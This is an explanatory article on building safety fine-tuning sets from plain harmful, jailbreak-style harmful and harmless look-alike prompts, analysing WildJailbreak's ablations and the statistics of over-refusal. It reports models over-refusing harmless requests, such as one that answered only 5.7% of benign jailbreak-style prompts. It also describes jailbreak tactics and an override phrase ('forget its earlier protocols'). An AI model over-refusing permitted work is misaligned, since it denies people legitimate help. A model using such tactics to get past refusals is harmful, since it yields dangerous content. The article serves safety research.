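# Mixing adversarial, plainly harmful and harmless look-alike prompts in safety training sets

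## What does a safety training set contain?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually happens alongside instruction training, in which the model learns to do what users ask. A model that follows every instruction will also follow criminal ones, so developers add a safety set, a collection of examples meant to show the model when to refuse and when to answer on sensitive subjects. They mix it with general data, such as ordinary chat, mathematics and code. If the safety set contains only dangerous requests followed by refusals, the model may learn to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds.

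Safety data can enter training at three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a finished response to each prompt. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used method. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The Allen Institute for AI used all three to train its open Olmo 3 models. For the "Think" version, which reasons before it answers, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists safety prompts in the first two stages, but only mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat in the third.

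A refusal example for supervised fine-tuning consists of a prompt and a response that declines it. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) includes one whose prompt is "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The response apologises, declines because burglary is against the law, and offers help with something legal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides responses like this into a refusal statement (the stock "Sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. Harmless prompts in the safety set come with ordinary helpful answers.

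### Four kinds of prompt

Prompts on sensitive subjects vary independently in what the person wants and how the person phrases it. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the public safety training set WildJailbreak, combines these two differences to get four kinds of prompt. Here is an example of each for someone who wants to get into a locked car.

| | Harmful intent | Harmless intent |
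|---|---|---|
| Plain form | Plain harmful prompt: how to get into a stranger's car unnoticed | Plain benign look-alike: how to get into one's own car with the keys locked inside |
| Adversarial form | Adversarial harmful prompt: the request about the stranger's car, inside an invented scenario meant to get past refusal | Adversarial benign prompt: the locked-out owner's question, inside the same sort of scenario |

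The paper's word for "plain" is "vanilla". Both harmless kinds are contrast prompts, chosen because they resemble harmful ones. A request for a pancake recipe is also harmless, but it doesn't resemble a harmful prompt, so it belongs with the general data.

An adversarial harmful prompt is what most people call a jailbreak. The user might give the model a character to play, claim a profession or permission, set the request in a novel, or begin with a disclaimer, and often combines several of these. One example in WildJailbreak asks for a patient's therapy records, supposedly for a memory-recovery study, and includes a spreadsheet layout for the model to fill in. These tactics don't change what a person could do with the answer, so the model should still refuse.

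Adversarial benign prompts, one of the four types, are harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. One in WildJailbreak tells the model to forget its earlier protocols, proposes a code language, and then asks why left-handed people might face bias at work. The argument for including these prompts is that without them, every elaborate, scheming-sounding prompt in the safety set ends in a refusal, and a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing anything written in that style.

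Whether a prompt counts as harmful depends partly on policy. WildJailbreak's plain harmful examples include a request to diagnose the user's symptoms and say whether they amount to a psychotic disorder, though plenty of people would want a careful answer to that. Bianchi and colleagues' training data includes a refusal to list the worst insults. A model trained on such labels learns the policy behind them, so some of its refusals will be scored as mistakes on a test that uses a different policy.

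### Two error rates

The standard measure of failure on harmful prompts is the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for N test prompts x₁ … x_N, all aimed at drawing out one harmful behaviour y from a model f:

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

The classifier c returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Researchers often call it a judge, and it is usually another language model. ASR is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, so lower is better.

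The matching failure on harmless prompts is over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

A claim that one training mix is better than another needs both the ASR and the over-refusal rate, which together make up a model's operating point. A program that replies "I can't help with that" to everything has an ASR of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100%. A model that never refuses has an over-refusal rate of zero, but it will also help with harmful requests such as how to steal a car.

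Four tests recur in this literature:

- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone. Used as they stand, they are mostly plain harmful prompts; researchers also use them as raw material for jailbreaks.
- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, hand-written as near neighbours: killing a Python process, killing a person.
- OR-Bench has 80,000 machine-written safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused, and 600 toxic prompts to expose models that answer everything.
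- The WildJailbreak test sets cover the adversarial row of the table, with 2,000 harmful prompts and a much smaller number of harmless ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* gives that number as 250 in its main text and 210 in its appendix; *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) also lists 210. At that size a single prompt moves the rate by about half a percentage point.

Some real models refuse or answer almost every adversarial prompt, whether or not it is harmful. Ettinger and colleagues ran the WildJailbreak tests on K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter open model, and it refused 99.6% of the adversarial harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the adversarial benign ones. Its XSTest score of 87.9% correct doesn't reflect this, because XSTest prompts are all plain. Over-refusal on plain look-alikes and over-refusal on adversarial ones are evidently separate quantities. Qwen 3 32B, in its thinking mode,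 refused only 12.6% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts and answered every harmless one. Ettinger and colleagues average the two WildJailbreak results for use in their overall safety score, and the two models get similar averages, about 53 for K2-V2 and 56 for Qwen, despite having opposite faults.

Evidence conflicts on whether over-refusal and harmful compliance have to trade off. If they do, changing the training mix can only reduce one by increasing the other. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting safe ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models on OR-Bench and three other tests and found essentially no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B over-refused 0.26% of the time and complied harmfully 29.71%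 of the time. Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%, while Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%.

Different measurements probably explain part of the disagreement. Cui and colleagues computed their correlation on the hard subset and counted rejections of toxic prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas count either a rejection or a safe answer to a toxic prompt as a success, and the width of their confidence intervals suggests they used all 80,000 safe prompts. Neither correlation shows what happens when one developer changes the mix of training prompts, since the models differ in many other ways. But the Qwen result rules out a fixed trade-off between safety on toxic prompts and refusal of safe ones.

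Over-refusal is measured more consistently than harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models label the same responses. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36, with most of the disagreement on answers that hedge or help indirectly. For Llama-3.1-8B on a hate-speech test, one judge's labels gave a harmful-compliance rate of 0.11% and the other's gave 1.12%. Mazeika and colleagues found that under older scoring methods, changing how much text the model may generate could shift ASR by up to 30%. Over-refusal rates also depend on whether they include partial refusals, where the model declines and then answers anyway. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is either 38%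 or about 60%. Comparing two mixes within one paper is much safer than comparing ASRs across papers.

### Share and composition

The safety share is the fraction of all the training data that comes from the safety set, and the composition is the proportion of each kind of prompt within that set. For its main training run, the WildJailbreak team added 200,000 examples from its safety set, 50,000 of each of four kinds, to 300,000 general examples. The safety share was therefore 40%, with each kind making up 10% of all the training data. The team had first removed refusals from the general data by keyword, after noticing that some of them declined a harmful request and then complied. Those refusals would have acted as extra safety data not included in the 40%, and some would have taught the model bad behavior.

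The share of safety prompts varies widely between training mixes. In the supervised fine-tuning mix for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million prompts are safety prompts. That is about 4%, a tenth of the share in the WildJailbreak run.

Experimenters can easily change both quantities by accident. If someone deletes the 100,000 harmless prompts from the mix of 500,000 without replacing them, the safety set goes from half harmful to entirely harmful. Its share of the mix also falls from 40% to 25%, while harmful prompts rise from 20% of the whole mix to 25%. If over-refusal then increases, the missing harmless prompts are probably the first explanation to consider, but the larger proportion of refusals in training could also be responsible. Replacing the deleted prompts with other data avoids some of this problem, though the replacement data might itself affect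 over-refusal.

### The first experiments, in 2023

Bianchi and colleagues built their own dataset for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* because they knew of no public instruction dataset designed for safety. They drew 2,000 questions at random from a collection that Anthropic had gathered by paying people to provoke a model into harmful answers. They had GPT-3.5-turbo reword the questions as instructions and write safe responses, most of which were refusals. Then they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 general examples from the Alpaca dataset plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of the safety examples. Safety examples made up at most about 9% of the training set.

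The models in this study are now several generations old, and its 2,000 safety examples are a hundredth of the safety set in the WildJailbreak run, but its findings shaped later work. Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to drop with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. General ability barely changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, was 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

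Refusals of harmless questions also rose with the number of safety examples, as measured on 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. With 2,000 examples, more than half of the prompts drew what the authors called exaggerated safety. They suspected that the training set had too few examples resembling the XSTest prompts. Nearly all their safety data came from the plain harmful cell of the table above. They deliberately left out jailbreaks, reasoning that direct requests are more common.

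One experiment changed the kind of prompt while keeping the number of prompts the same. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I…") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") more often than models trained on instructions did. This small difference in form limited how far the refusals carried over from questions to instructions.

The experiment could not show why over-refusal rose, because each increase in safety data also added more one-sided data, and no arm included contrast prompts. The wording of the responses may also have contributed. Kim and Kim combined 256 safety examples from the same dataset with 1,024 general ones and edited only the responses. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when the responses gave a refusal statement followed by a rationale, and with 71% when they gave the rationale alone. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at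 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The prompts were the same in both runs, so at least some of the over-refusal this data produces comes from the stock apology at the start of the answer.

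## How are the four kinds of prompt made?

WildJailbreak was the first public training set to cover all four kinds of prompt, and language models wrote nearly all of it. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes two stages of prompt writing. GPT-4 first wrote plain prompts, half harmful and half harmless. GPT-4 and Mixtral-8×7B then rewrote them in the style of jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. The released set has 261,534 examples.

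| Kind | Examples | Share | Source of the prompt | Source of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | 19.1% | GPT-4, from a list of risks | GPT-3.5 refusal |
| Plain benign look-alike | 50,050 | 19.1% | GPT-4, from XSTest's types and sensitive topics | GPT-3.5 answer |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | 31.6% | Rewrite of a plain harmful prompt | The plain prompt's refusal, copied |
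| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | 30.1% | Rewrite of a plain look-alike | New GPT-3.5 answer |

### Writing the plain prompts

For the harmful prompts, the team gave GPT-4 a list of risk categories in four groups: malicious uses, harmful language, misinformation and privacy. Each category came with five hand-collected examples. The paper's text gives 13 categories, but its table lists 12. The correct number is probably 13, since 50,050 is exactly 13 × 3,850. The team then removed near-duplicates by looking for shared runs of words, and used its own harm classifier to remove prompts that posed no risk.

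The categories are broad. One example prompt asks how to smuggle narcotics across borders, and another asks for the full script of *Avengers: Endgame* for a school project, which counts as harmful because of copyright. In the training data, the target response to both is a refusal.

The harmless prompts follow two templates. The first is Röttger and colleagues' XSTest list of ten types of safe prompt, each of which resembles an unsafe prompt in a different way. A homonym prompt uses a dangerous word in a safe sense, as in hacking through a jungle. A safe-target prompt applies a violent verb to an acceptable target, as in exterminating household pests. Other types include questions about violence inside a video game, the definition of a crime, or the private details of a fictional character. The second template covers harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as copyright, crime and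 sex. One example is how to check that a piece of art isn't stolen before buying it.

WildJailbreak covers all ten XSTest types, so XSTest is a less independent test of models trained on WildJailbreak than of other models. A model trained on WildJailbreak that scores well on XSTest may do worse on kinds of harmless look-alike prompts that XSTest leaves out.

GPT-4 wrote the harmless prompts from these templates rather than by editing harmful ones, so they are not boundary pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless prompt share a subject and differ only in what they ask for. The two plain halves also differ in ways unrelated to intent. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports counts of three-word phrases in the data, and "how can I" appears 7,466 times in the harmless half and at most 415 times in the harmful half, where common phrases include "provide me with" and "instructions on how". The harmless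 prompts therefore lean towards questions and the harmful ones towards orders, so a model could fit the data slightly better by learning to refuse orders. The general data contains many harmless orders, which should counteract some of this. The risk is still plausible, because Bianchi and colleagues had already found that refusals learned from questions carried over imperfectly to instructions.

### Rewriting them as jailbreaks

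The team needed a large supply of tactics, meaning reusable ways to disguise the plain prompts, and took them from real users. It started with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. It then fed the users' prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer.

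Researchers read roughly 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then restated the underlying request in every prompt in the collection and labelled the tactics around it, including tactics not among the 35. It found 105,438 uses of a tactic, and merging those with similar definitions left 5,688 distinct clusters. Prompts from the chat logs combined more than six tactics on average, compared with fewer than two in a sample of 500 prompts from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data.

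For each training example, the team gave the rewriting model a plain prompt and two to seven tactics sampled from the 500 most frequent clusters. They instructed the model to make exactly the same request in a less obvious way. Harmless prompts went through the same process.

Rewriting sometimes fails. The new prompt may drift to another subject, or hide the request so thoroughly that nothing harmful remains. The team used one filter for each problem:

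- The off-topic filter is a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It removes rewrites that contradict the original request.
- The low-risk filter is the team's harm classifier again. It removes rewrites of harmful prompts that no longer look harmful. For rewrites of harmless prompts the team reversed it, keeping only those that the classifier rated low-risk.

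The filters seem to remove ineffective prompts. In a separate experiment, the team attacked the model Vicuna-7B with rewritten prompts, using 41 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Adding both filters cut the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack from 3.64 to 2.46, while the share of behaviours that the team eventually elicited stayed at 95.1%.

The rewriting also makes the harmful and benign prompts look more alike, which a contrast set needs. "You are a" is the most common three-word phrase in both the adversarial harmful and the adversarial benign prompts. But "Imagine you are" occurs 11,588 times in the adversarial benign prompts and only 6,668 times in the adversarial harmful ones, although there are more adversarial harmful prompts overall. This difference may come from the cleaning, because the team removed some harmful prompts with repetitive openings such as "Imagine",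 and the paper describes no such step for benign ones.

### Choosing the responses

The team told GPT-3.5 to refuse plain harmful prompts while being as helpful as possible, for instance by warning the user and suggesting a legitimate alternative. In one published example, it refuses a request for instructions on torture, mentions international law and recommends lawful interviewing methods. Responses like this probably teach a more useful refusal than a bare "no". But the example still starts with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", and Kim and Kim's experiment suggests that such stock openings cause some over-refusal by themselves.

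Each adversarial harmful prompt gets a copy of the refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for its plain version. This refusal addresses the underlying request without mentioning the scenario around it, so the model may learn to treat the scenario as irrelevant. Later work explicitly aims for this. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs plain and disguised versions of harmful requests, and keeps the pairs where the model refuses the plain version but answers the disguised one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to give the disguised request the same refusal it would give the direct one.

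Copying does cost variety. WildJailbreak has 132,778 harmful prompts but at most 50,050 different refusals, so each refusal appears about 2.7 times on average.

For adversarial benign prompts, GPT-3.5 directly answered the rewritten prompt, including its scenario. Together, the two adversarial sets probably train a model to go along with a strange scenario when the request inside it is harmless and to drop the scenario when the request is harmful. Any refusals among GPT-3.5's answers would undercut this, and the paper doesn't mention removing them.

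Two later projects reused the prompts with different responses and got very different results. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drew 12,500 prompts of each kind from WildJailbreak. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each prompt five times, and the team kept the roughly 40,000 prompts for which a judge rated all five answers safe. The team then fine-tuned R1-7B, a smaller reasoning model, on those prompts with one of two sets of responses.

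| R1-7B | Safe responses to WildJailbreak attacks | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| With GPT-3.5's responses | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| With the reasoning model's responses | 61.2% | 39.6% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the safety of the GPT-3.5 version to that model's strict moderation. The lack of reasoning in GPT-3.5's responses may matter as well. When the team forced the untrained R1-7B to skip its reasoning, the share of safe responses rose to 89.2%. So the GPT-3.5 data may partly have taught the model to skip its reasoning, which would also explain the damage to its coding. The comparison doesn't include over-refusal, so some of the 96.8% could come from the model refusing too much in general.

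In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used the SafeChain prompts but had each model write its own training responses. For harmful prompts, they added an instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful responses to 51.1% of WildJailbreak attacks before training, 43.9% after training on the SafeChain responses and 29.2% after training on its own. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed low, at 1.2%, 1.6% and 2.0% respectively. The model's average score on four reasoning tests fell from 64.9% to 60.9% with the SafeChain responses, but only to 64.4% with its own.

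These effects are large, given that the mix of prompts stayed the same. Two safety sets with the same composition can produce quite different models, so comparing sets isolates the effect of composition only if their responses come from the same source.

### The proportions people actually train on

The released set is nearly balanced between harmful and harmless prompts, at 1.03 to 1, but 62% of the prompts are adversarial. The paper doesn't explain that figure, which seems to result from how many rewrites the team generated and how many passed the filters.

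The equal sample in the team's main training run includes nearly all the plain prompts but only about three-fifths of the adversarial ones. The paper's comparisons of training with and without each kind start from this equal mix, so they don't directly show the effect of training on the full download.

Filtering can shift the proportions further. Cao, Xu and colleagues (*Reasoned Safety Alignment*, 2025) started from the whole of WildJailbreak and had other models answer the prompts, using one without safety training for the harmful prompts. They kept harmful prompts only if a judge rated the answer unsafe, and harmless prompts only if the judge rated it safe. They also removed examples with inconsistent safety explanations. This left 63,463 WildJailbreak prompts and reduced the harmful share from 51% to 43%.

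### How many of the labels are wrong?

In most of WildJailbreak, a prompt counts as harmful because GPT-4 was asked to write a harmful prompt or because a model rewrote a harmful one. The team checked these labels mainly with its own harm classifier, a fine-tuned Llama-2 7B. The classifier was trained on 8,786 harmful and 7,486 harmless prompts, most of them labelled by GPT-4. The team ran GPT-4 four times on each of those, with different instructions, and used the label only when all four runs agreed.

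To test the classifier, the team paid crowdworkers to label prompts and kept 3,091 on which at least two workers agreed. The classifier matched the human label on 90% of the plain prompts and 81% of the adversarial ones. Accuracy on the full range of prompts may be lower, because the test leaves out prompts the workers couldn't agree on.

An accuracy of 81% doesn't mean that 19% of the adversarial labels are wrong. Most rewrites presumably keep the intent of the original, and the classifier only has to catch the exceptions. Suppose that a fraction d of harmful prompts become harmless when rewritten, and that the classifier is right with probability a on both kinds. The share of wrong labels among the prompts it keeps is then:

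d(1 − a) / [d(1 − a) + (1 − d)a]

If d is 20% and a is 81%, this comes to about 5.5%, or about 4,600 of the 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts. The 20% is an illustration, since the paper doesn't measure how often rewriting removes the harm. The formula assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the rewriter's, which is optimistic because a prompt with well-hidden intent is hard for both.

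The filter makes the labels cleaner but also removes some of the hardest examples. Under the same assumption, it discards 19% of the rewrites that are still harmful, probably the best-disguised ones. Used in reverse, it discards the harmless prompts that look most harmful, which are the ones it is most important to train a model to answer.

When a harmless prompt is mislabelled as harmful, it still gets a copied refusal, and the model learns to over-refuse. The opposite mistake does no damage if GPT-3.5 refuses the harmful prompt anyway, but it doesn't do so reliably. Three versions of GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to between 44% and 61% of the adversarial harmful test prompts in *WildTeaming at Scale*, although the team had selected those prompts for their success against at least one model.

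People mainly checked the classifier's test data and the harmless test set, in which at least three people judged each of the 210 prompts harmless. The paper reports no similar audit of the training prompts. The nearest evidence comes from a sister dataset whose adversarial prompts were made with the same rewriting method. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's labels with human votes on 500 items and found 92% agreement on whether the prompt was harmful. This is reassuring about the method, but the audit did not test the smaller classifier's labels.

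People agree only moderately on whether a prompt is harmful. On 1,725 test items in *WildGuard*, three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 for prompt harm, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So part of what looks like label noise is disagreement about policy, which better filtering won't remove.

Researchers also use these labels to score other systems. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests a jailbreak detector on 12,006 adversarial WildJailbreak prompts. The official test sets have only about 2,200, so most of the 12,006 must come from the training data. If a harmless prompt is mislabelled as harmful and the detector correctly recognises it as harmless, that counts as an error.

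## What happens when one kind of prompt is left out?

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from *WildTeaming at Scale*, which reports an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of the training data to see what each part contributes. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. The base version has had no chat or safety training. The main model made two passes over the mix described earlier, with 300,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples of each kind. Five other models got the same general data with a reduced safety set, and one got no safety set. Refusals had already been filtered out of the general data, so the models had little besides the safety examples to learn refusal from.

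| Safety set | HarmBench ASR | XSTest safe prompts refused | WildJailbreak ASR | Adversarial benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 8.4% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only, both forms | 5.7% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain only, harmful and benign | 1.9% | 6.4% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 10.4% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
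| Adversarial only, harmful and benign | 20.8% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 7.2% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

The HarmBench column covers 159 harmful requests put directly to the model. HarmBench's own classifier labeled which answers were harmful, and GPT-4 labeled which were refusals.

The team concluded that all four kinds are "indispensable" for a good balance of safety, helpfulness and general ability. But the team tried only seven of the 16 possible safety sets, counting the empty one, and none of the seven leaves out exactly one kind. For example, the team didn't remove only the plain benign look-alikes from the full mix, which would have directly tested whether they are indispensable. Six pairs of rows in the table do differ by a single kind, and these pairs are the most informative part of the experiment.

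### Each form of harmful prompt mostly covers its own form

Training without the two adversarial kinds of prompt raises the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 57.5%, from 1.7% with the full mix. Leaving out the two plain kinds instead raises the rate on HarmBench from 3.1% to 20.8%, an increase from 5 harmful answers to 33.

Comparing training sets that differ by one kind of prompt shows that most of this comes from the harmful prompts. Adding adversarial harmful prompts to plain harmful ones cuts WildJailbreak ASR from 58.2% to 0.2%, and adding plain harmful prompts to adversarial harmful ones cuts HarmBench ASR from 32.1% to 5.7%. These drops are far too large to be due to chance in the selection of test prompts.

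Some protection carries over from one form to the other, but unevenly. Compared with using no safety data, training on the two adversarial kinds cuts harmful answers to direct requests by about 65%, while training on the two plain kinds cuts harmful answers to disguised requests by only about 19%. A developer who could use only one form would therefore get broader protection by training on adversarial prompts, though the model would still answer about a fifth of HarmBench's direct requests.

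The model trained only on adversarial harmful prompts had the oddest results of the seven, giving harmful answers to 1.0% of the disguised requests and 32.1% of the direct ones. The team made the disguised test prompts by rewriting HarmBench's standard behaviours, so the two tests cover much the same requests. This model often refuses a disguised version of a request that it would answer when asked directly. It seems to have learned to refuse a style of writing as well as, or instead of, a kind of request.

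The paper also describes the plain-only model as the best against plain harmful prompts, because it gave 3 harmful answers and the full-mix model gave 5. The appendix adds HarmBench's copyright requests and its requests that come with a passage of context. On this larger set, the full-mix model does better, with an ASR of 9.1% compared with 12.8% for the plain-only model. These results give little reason to think that adversarial data makes a model worse at refusing direct requests.

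### Harmless prompts written like jailbreaks

Leaving out adversarial benign prompts has the clearest effect on over-refusal. A model whose safety set contains only adversarial harmful prompts refuses 54.8% of adversarial benign prompts, compared with 2.8% when the set also includes adversarial benign prompts. A model trained on both kinds of harmful prompts refuses 54.4%, compared with 1.6% for the full mix.

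A model trained only on plainly harmful prompts refuses just 2.0% of adversarial benign prompts, but it also gives harmful answers to 58.2% of adversarial harmful prompts. It rarely refuses harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks because it has mostly not learned to refuse jailbreaks, not because it can tell the two apart.

This suggests that a developer whose safety set has no jailbreaks can probably manage without adversarial benign prompts, but needs them once it adds jailbreaks, at least with this kind of training. The next section covers why refusal spreads from harmful prompts to harmless ones despite 300,000 ordinary examples with helpful answers.

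A refusal rate of 54% on this test doesn't mean that the model would refuse half of what people ask it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, which uses the same adversarial benign prompts together with XSTest, warns that they are not representative of user queries. For example, few people with a harmless question tell a chatbot to forget its earlier protocols. The test is more useful for showing what a model has learned than for estimating how often it will refuse harmless requests from its users.

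*WildTeaming at Scale* gives two sizes for this test set, 250 and 210 prompts, but the ablation almost certainly used 250. With 250 prompts, every possible refusal rate is a multiple of 0.4%, as are all the reported rates, including 0.8%, 1.2%, 1.6% and 54.4%. With 210, two refusals would come to 1.0% and three to 1.4%, and neither figure appears. The team may have dropped 40 prompts before releasing the set.

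### Three prompts out of 250

The case for including plain benign look-alikes is much weaker. According to the paper, the model trained only on harmful prompts does poorly on over-refusal, both on XSTest and on the adversarial benign test. But on XSTest, that model refused 25 of the 250 safe prompts (10.0%), while the full-mix model refused 22 (8.8%).

A 95% confidence interval shows how much of a difference like this could come from the choice of test prompts. For two refusal rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n prompts, the usual approximation is:

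(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With p₁ = 0.100, p₂ = 0.088 and n = 250, the square root is 0.026, so the difference is 1.2 percentage points, plus or minus 5.1. Here is the same calculation for the other comparisons relevant to harmless prompts. A positive reduction means the model refused less after the team added harmless prompts.

| Harmless prompts added | Test | Refusals before and after | Reduction in points (95% interval) |
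|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, to both harmful kinds | XSTest safe prompts | 25 → 22 | 1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) |
| Plain look-alikes, to plain harmful | XSTest safe prompts | 26 → 16 | 4.0 (−0.9 to 8.9) |
| Both kinds, to both harmful kinds | Adversarial benign | 136 → 4 | 52.8 (46.4 to 59.2) |
| Adversarial benign, to adversarial harmful | Adversarial benign | 137 → 7 | 52.0 (45.5 to 58.5) |

Both XSTest intervals include zero, while the two for adversarial benign prompts are nowhere near it.

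The formula treats the two models as if they had answered different prompts, but they answered the same ones, and comparing them prompt by prompt can be more sensitive. The paper doesn't give results for each prompt. The strongest evidence of a difference would be if the harmful-only model refused every prompt that the full-mix model refused, plus three more. Even then, if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way 25% of the time (2 × ½³). So 25 refusals against 22 is weak evidence of a difference, however the refusals overlap.

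The gap between 26 and 16 refusals is more promising. It would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the model with 16 refusals refused no more than five prompts that the other model answered. This is also the experiment's only comparison that isolates the effect of plain look-alikes. But 16 seems unusually low. In a separate series of runs with half the general data, eight more models trained on plain harmful prompts and plain look-alikes refused between 19 and 22 of the safe prompts.

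Pooling all the runs gives a better estimate. Across the main experiment and the runs at other sizes, the team trained 23 models with plain look-alikes in the safety set. These models refused about 20 of XSTest's safe prompts on average, and none refused more than 22. The two models trained with plain harmful prompts but no harmless ones refused 25 and 26. The runs differ in size, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests a small real effect of about two percentage points.

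Even that may not be a pure gain, because adding plain look-alikes to plain harmful prompts also reduced refusals of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, from 181 to 167. The paper combines the two halves of XSTest into an F1 score, which rewards refusing unsafe prompts and penalises refusing safe ones. The score fell from 88.9 to 87.2. It also fell in the other two comparisons with and without harmless prompts, from 88.1 to 87.6 and from 86.8 to 85.5. By this measure, harmless prompts made the models slightly less likely to refuse either kind of prompt and no better at telling them apart. However, the GPT-4 judge checked only for refusals, and a model can answer an unsafe prompt without saying anything harmful.

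The experiment therefore gives good evidence that plain harmful, adversarial harmful and adversarial benign prompts are all indispensable if the developer wants the model to resist jailbreaks. It doesn't establish that plain benign look-alikes are indispensable. It also gives no real support to the claim that any of the four kinds is needed for general ability, since scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ranged only from 49.3% to 49.9% across the six models with safety data.

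These results don't show that plain look-alikes are useless, because XSTest had little room to detect a benefit. The model with no safety data already refused 8.4% of the safe prompts, and harmful-only training raised that by only about two points. Some of those refusals may have been warnings that a request was improper, which the GPT-4 judge also counted. In the 2023 experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, 2,000 one-sided safety examples produced exaggerated safety on more than half of the XSTest prompts they used, so plain look-alikes would have had much more to correct there. The two experiments differ in their general data, refusals and scoring, so it's hard to say which difference matters most.

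### Harmless prompts also made the models safer

The paper presents the harmless prompts as a remedy for over-refusal. In its results, models trained with these prompts also usually gave fewer harmful answers, a benefit the paper hardly discusses.

Two further tests help to show this. The first has 300 prompts that combine HarmBench requests with templates from Do-Anything-Now (DAN), a collection of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared. The second, ToxiGen, gives the model toxic statements about minority groups and measures how often its continuation is toxic.

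| Harmless prompts added | HarmBench ASR | DAN ASR | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, to both harmful kinds | 5.7% → 3.1% | 36.7% → 14.0% | 1.8% → 0.2% |
| Plain look-alikes, to plain harmful | 5.0% → 1.9% | 49.3% → 43.7% | 16.6% → 4.5% |
| Adversarial benign, to adversarial harmful | 32.1% → 20.8% | 44.3% → 16.0% | 15.5% → 0.1% |

The models trained with harmless prompts did better in all nine comparisons. Some differences are small. On HarmBench, for example, the model trained with plain look-alikes gave 3 harmful answers, compared with 8 without them. The drop in attack success rate on DAN is large, from 44.3% to 16.0%, with an interval of roughly 21 to 35 points for the difference.

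Adding benign prompts did make the models slightly more vulnerable to WildJailbreak's own attacks. The attack success rate rose from 1.0% to 2.5% when adversarial benign prompts were added to adversarial harmful ones, and from 0.2% to 1.7% when training went from both harmful kinds to the full mix.

The harmless prompts probably keep the model from learning to refuse anything written in WildJailbreak's style. Doing so works on test attacks in that style but fails on DAN templates, which look different. When about half of the prompts in WildJailbreak's style get helpful answers, the model has to rely more on the request itself, and a harmful request is still recognisable inside an unfamiliar template. This explanation also fits the model that refused disguised requests and answered direct ones, though the experiment doesn't test it directly.

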